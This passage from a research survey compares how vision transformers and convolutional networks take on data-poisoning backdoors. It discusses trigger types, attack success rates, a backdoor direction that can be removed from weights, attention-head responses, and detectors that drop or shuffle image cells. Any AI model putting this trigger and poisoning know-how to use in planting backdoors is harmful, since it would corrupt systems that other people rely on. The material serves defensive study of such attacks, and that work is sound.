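Wu and colleagues left out such extras, which makes their benchmark simpler but treats the two families unequally. A plain recipe is close to what ResNets normally get and far from what transformers usually need when trained from scratch. Giving every network the full DeiT recipe would create the opposite problem. A fair test would run both recipes on both families.

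### Crossing architecture with pretraining

None of these studies trains a ViT and a CNN both from random weights and from matched pretrained weights and then compares all four under the same attack. There may be no published study that does. The quantity of interest would be

(ViT - CNN, pretrained) - (ViT - CNN, from scratch)

where each bracket is a difference in ASR, or better in log-odds. If the result is near zero, the gap between the architectures doesn't depend on pretraining. If it's large, a statement such as "transformers are easier to backdoor" holds only for a particular starting point.

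Two studies suggest that pretraining may have a large effect. Doan and colleagues' pretrained DeiT had a slightly higher BadNets attack success rate (ASR) than their ResNet-18 on GTSRB. When Lee and colleagues trained from scratch on the same dataset, DeiT-T's average ASR was 17 points lower than ResNet-18's. The studies used different attacks, network sizes and training, so the gap between their results is a poor estimate of pretraining's effect. But the reversal is plausible, because transformers trained from scratch on small datasets are also worse at learning ordinary classes.

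Small datasets are poorly suited to the from-scratch experiment, because a ViT that learns everything badly would look robust. ImageNet is a better choice. Subramanya and colleagues report frozen-backbone and from-scratch results on it for ViT-Small, but only the frozen-backbone result for ResNet-50. Training a ResNet-50 from scratch on the same five class pairs would show whether its attack success rate rises as much as ViT-Small's did when the poison could affect every weight.

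## Measurements inside the networks

Differences in pretraining and training recipe could explain much of the gap between transformers and CNNs. If architecture also matters, the two should process triggers differently internally, and the difference should depend on the type of trigger. Several groups have examined the internals of backdoored networks, but most studied only transformers.

### A backdoor direction in 33 transformers

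Karayalçin and colleagues worked mainly with the public ViT-B/16 networks from BackdoorBench. They took images in pairs, one clean and one with the trigger added, and recorded the activations of both at every layer. Averaging the differences over all pairs gives a vector for layer l:

r_l = average of (activations with trigger - activations without)

They call this the backdoor direction. They computed one version from the class token alone and another from all tokens together.

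Such an average exists for any trigger in any network, so it doesn't prove that the network uses it. To test that, they added the direction to the activations of clean images, which should make the network output the target class. They also subtracted it from the activations of triggered images, which should bring back the original class. Finally, they removed the direction from the weights. For each matrix W that writes to the running total that the residual connections carry from layer to layer, they substituted

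W' = W - r rᵀ W

with r scaled to length 1. The subtracted term is the part of the output that lies along r, so no layer can write in that direction any more.

The averages below cover the 33 networks with an ASR of at least 90%. All figures except the number of networks are percentages, and the adding and subtracting used all tokens.

| Dataset | Networks | ASR before | ASR on clean images, direction added | Triggered images classified correctly, direction subtracted | ASR, direction removed from weights | Clean accuracy before removal | Clean accuracy after removal |
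|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 87.5 | 39.5 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 51.9 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 | 93.7 | 53.8 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 |

Removing a single direction from the weights cut the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. This is good evidence that the direction carries the backdoor and isn't just a side effect of the trigger. Steering only the class token worked less well. Adding the direction gave an ASR of 67.6%, and subtracting it restored the correct class for only 21.3% of triggered images.

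The removal failed for one attack, the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, whose ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9% at a poison rate of 5%. A trigger whose parts look different in different tokens may need more than one direction, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the removal worked against the same attack on CIFAR-10.

The 33 networks exclude those trained on CIFAR-100 with BadNets, where ASR was 39.5% at a poison rate of 1%, 78.7% at 5% and 85.8% at 10%. The study describes backdoors that have already formed, but susceptibility depends on how easily they form.

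Most importantly, Karayalçin and colleagues analysed no CNN, and a ResNet might well contain a backdoor direction that works just as cleanly. The closest measurement on CNNs is Wu and colleagues' backdoor activation ratio, but it scores single neurons rather than directions, so its results can't be compared with theirs.

### When the trigger reaches the class token

Repeating the steering experiment at each layer shows where a ViT gathers the evidence for a trigger. Static triggers, such as BadNets, the blended cartoon and the optimised TrojanNN patch, put the same pattern in the same place in every image. For these, adding the all-token direction produces a high ASR even in the earliest layers, because each part of the pattern is still in its own token. Other triggers change different pixels in each image, and for these, adding a fixed vector in the early layers gives a lower ASR than the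 trigger itself.

The class-token direction has almost no effect in the early layers. Then, within two or three layers, its ASR rises sharply, presumably because attention has by then carried the trigger's signal to the class token. This happens earlier for the stealthy triggers: WaNet, BPP (which coarsens the image's colours) and SSBA (a separate invisible pattern for each image). For SSBA the rise came around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. In the DeiT-S and Swin-S networks that Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, class-token steering worked only in the last few layers for BadNets but from about the middle for WaNet. (Swin-S has no class token, so they used the average of all tokens.)

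Their explanation is that a stealthy trigger makes small changes that each token can reveal separately, while a static trigger needs a detector tied to a position. They didn't test this directly, but two other results fit it. They computed small adversarial perturbations that push clean images into the target class. On CIFAR-100 at 10% poisoning, these perturbations aligned with the backdoor direction for WaNet (an average cosine similarity of 0.72 at layer 7) but not for BadNets (0.08). They also built a detector that searches the weights alone for early layers that write strongly towards one class's output. It found WaNet and BPP easily and missed TrojanNN.

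None of these measurements explains why DeiTs learned the white square trigger better than ResNets did, but the faint cartoon trigger worse. The cartoon covers the whole image, as a warp does, but inside a ViT it behaves like a patch.

Patch triggers and blended triggers have different effects on attention heads, the parallel copies of self-attention within a layer. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the attention from the class token to each image patch in each head. On clean images, the heads attend to different places, and their attention is about equally spread out. A patch trigger draws nearly all heads to one spot, which raises the average cosine similarity between heads. With a blended trigger, some heads spread their attention over nearly the whole image and others focus on a few patches, so the entropy of their attention varies more from head to head.

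An uneven response across attention heads could explain why, in Yuan and colleagues' tests, the blended trigger hardly moved the DeiTs' attention but the attack still worked at alpha 0.04. If their maps averaged over heads, the average could have hidden the response. But the evidence for a contrast between patch and blended triggers is thin. All three patch attacks that Huang and colleagues tested use optimised patches, and one of them, BadViT, designs its patch to attract attention, so a plain white square might not capture every head. Their only blended attack targets a different network, the image encoder of the LLaVA language-and-vision model. They also tested no CNNs, which have no attention heads to compare.

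### Dropping and shuffling pieces of the image

Doan and colleagues cut each test image into a grid and either deleted random cells or shuffled all of them. They measured clean accuracy and attack success rate on both a vision transformer (ViT) and convolutional networks (VGG11, ResNet-18 and BiT). They proposed this as a defence, but it also tests what a backdoor depends on.

When cells of the image were dropped in the BadNets tests, ViT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB fell only slightly, even with almost half the image gone, while the CNNs' accuracy fell much more. The attack success rate, however, fell considerably on ViT after a small loss of content and held up better on the CNNs. Doan and colleagues suggest that CNNs and backdoors both rely on smaller regions of the image than ViTs do.

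Some of the difference in ASR may have nothing to do with the trigger. Suppose the trigger square fits inside one cell of an 8 by 8 grid. Dropping 6 cells at random then deletes it in 9% of trials, and dropping 32 deletes it in half of them. If a CNN still has an ASR well above 50% with half the cells gone, it must be outputting the target class for some images that no longer contain the trigger. In several experiments the CNNs' ASR rose as more cells disappeared, which also suggests this. A poisoned CNN may classify damaged images as the target class even without the trigger. Counting how many clean images it assigns to that class after the same damage would show how much of the ASR is due to the trigger.

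Shuffling gave the opposite pattern with ReFool's faint reflections. The ViT's clean accuracy dropped sharply and its ASR only slightly, while the two measures stayed closer together on the CNNs. The ViT's backdoor apparently depends on faint evidence inside each cell and hardly at all on how the cells are arranged. That seems to conflict with the position-dependent detectors that Karayalçin and colleagues describe for the blended cartoon, but a blurred reflection may look much the same in every cell, whereas the cartoon's cells hold different parts, such as an ear or a bow. The shuffling result also needs the same check on clean images, since a ViT might assign scrambled images to the target class by default.

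Doan and colleagues turned the probes into a detector, which flags an image if its prediction changes unusually often under dropping or unusually rarely under shuffling. The share of ReFool images it caught, in percent:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 90.0 | 84.1 | 90.9 |
| DeiT | 66.8 | 83.6 | 85.3 |
| VGG11 | 18.0 | 80.0 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 48.9 | 80.2 | 12.0 |
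| BiT | 79.1 | 83.3 | 5.1 |

The two families differ greatly on TinyImageNet but hardly at all on GTSRB. The detector's thresholds also differ between networks. On TinyImageNet, it wrongly flagged 12.3% of clean images for ViT and 1.1% for BiT, and a stricter threshold catches fewer triggers. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, it caught 90% of triggered images on both ViT and BiT, but its false alarm rates differed (0.5% against 12.3%).

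### Heat maps

Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, also seem to differ between the two families. Subramanya and colleagues found that the maps highlight the trigger of the hidden-trigger attack in transformers but not in CNNs. When they blacked out the highlighted region, the ASR fell from 61.4% to 16.4% on ViT-Base but rose from 34.8% to 37.2% on ResNet-50.

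The highlighting method differed between architectures, however. Grad-CAM, used for CNNs, builds a coarse map from the network's convolutional features, while GradRollOut, used for transformers, combines the attention weights of many layers. The failure on ResNet-50 could therefore be due to Grad-CAM. Earlier studies located visible BadNets triggers in CNNs with maps like Grad-CAM's, so such maps can sometimes reveal a CNN's reliance on a patch. On ViT-Base under WaNet, blocking the highlighted region lowered the ASR from 41.8% to 36.0%, and blocking a random region lowered it to 39.6%. With about 500 test images, that 3.6-point difference could be due to chance.

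### Attention as a smoothing filter

The most developed explanation for the blended result starts from the finding that ViTs respond less than CNNs to high-frequency detail. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) attribute this to self-attention, which smooths the content of the tokens by taking weighted averages. They describe attention as a low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies and preserves low ones such as gradual shading, and convolution as a high-pass filter.

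Their measurements on clean networks support this. ViT tended to reduce the high frequencies in its feature maps, while ResNet amplified them. When they added random noise limited to one frequency band, high-frequency noise reduced ResNet's accuracy far more than ViT's. Studies using filtered input images had similar results. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) found that ViT-B did better than a ResNet on the low-frequency content of images and worse on the high-frequency content, and *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found that CNNs depend more on high-frequency texture.

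A transformer does more than smooth, though. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that a ViT's components other than attention amplify all frequencies by the same factor, so they only slow the loss of high frequencies. But Park and Kim measured the layers between the attention layers and found that these layers, like the earliest attention layers, raise high frequencies.

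The link to backdoors is a hypothesis. Zeng and Park (2021) showed in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that many common triggers leave strong high-frequency traces, so a network that weakens high frequencies might learn those triggers poorly. The white square is a problem for this idea. It has sharp edges, and smoothing should weaken a token that differs abruptly from its neighbours, yet aligned squares are the triggers DeiTs learned best. Attention can avoid the smoothing by giving one token nearly all the weight, but then we can no longer use the filter to predict what happens to a patch.

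The filter also acts between tokens. A cartoon's fine outlines lie inside the tokens, so averaging over tokens doesn't blur them the way averaging over pixels would.

The way a transformer mixes tokens could make backdoor triggers either weaker or stronger. For segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) suggests that global mixing in ViT-B and DeiT-S weakens small local triggers. In Subramanya and colleagues' explanation of their attention swap, a few trigger tokens dominate instead. Neither study tested its explanation directly.

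Few experiments vary the frequency of a backdoor trigger, and two that do disagree. *FreqDoor* (2026), which attacks models that combine images and text, tests a fixed backdoored model with the trigger limited to one frequency band at a time. On InstructBLIP the ASR was 50.4% with the low band, 4.0% with the middle band and 3.2% with the high band. This fits the hypothesis, but the low-band change was also much stronger. The published similarity scores correspond to an average change of about 9 brightness levels out of 255 for the low band and 1 for the high band. The difference in ASR may therefore come more from the strength of the change than from how well the model responds to each frequency. The test also doesn't compare a ViT with a CNN.

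BackdoorBench's low-frequency attack is evidence to the contrary, since it worked on a CNN but failed on the ViTs. To separate the effect of frequency from that of strength, someone would have to scale a smooth trigger and a fine-grained one to the same average pixel change, then train a ViT and a ResNet on each.
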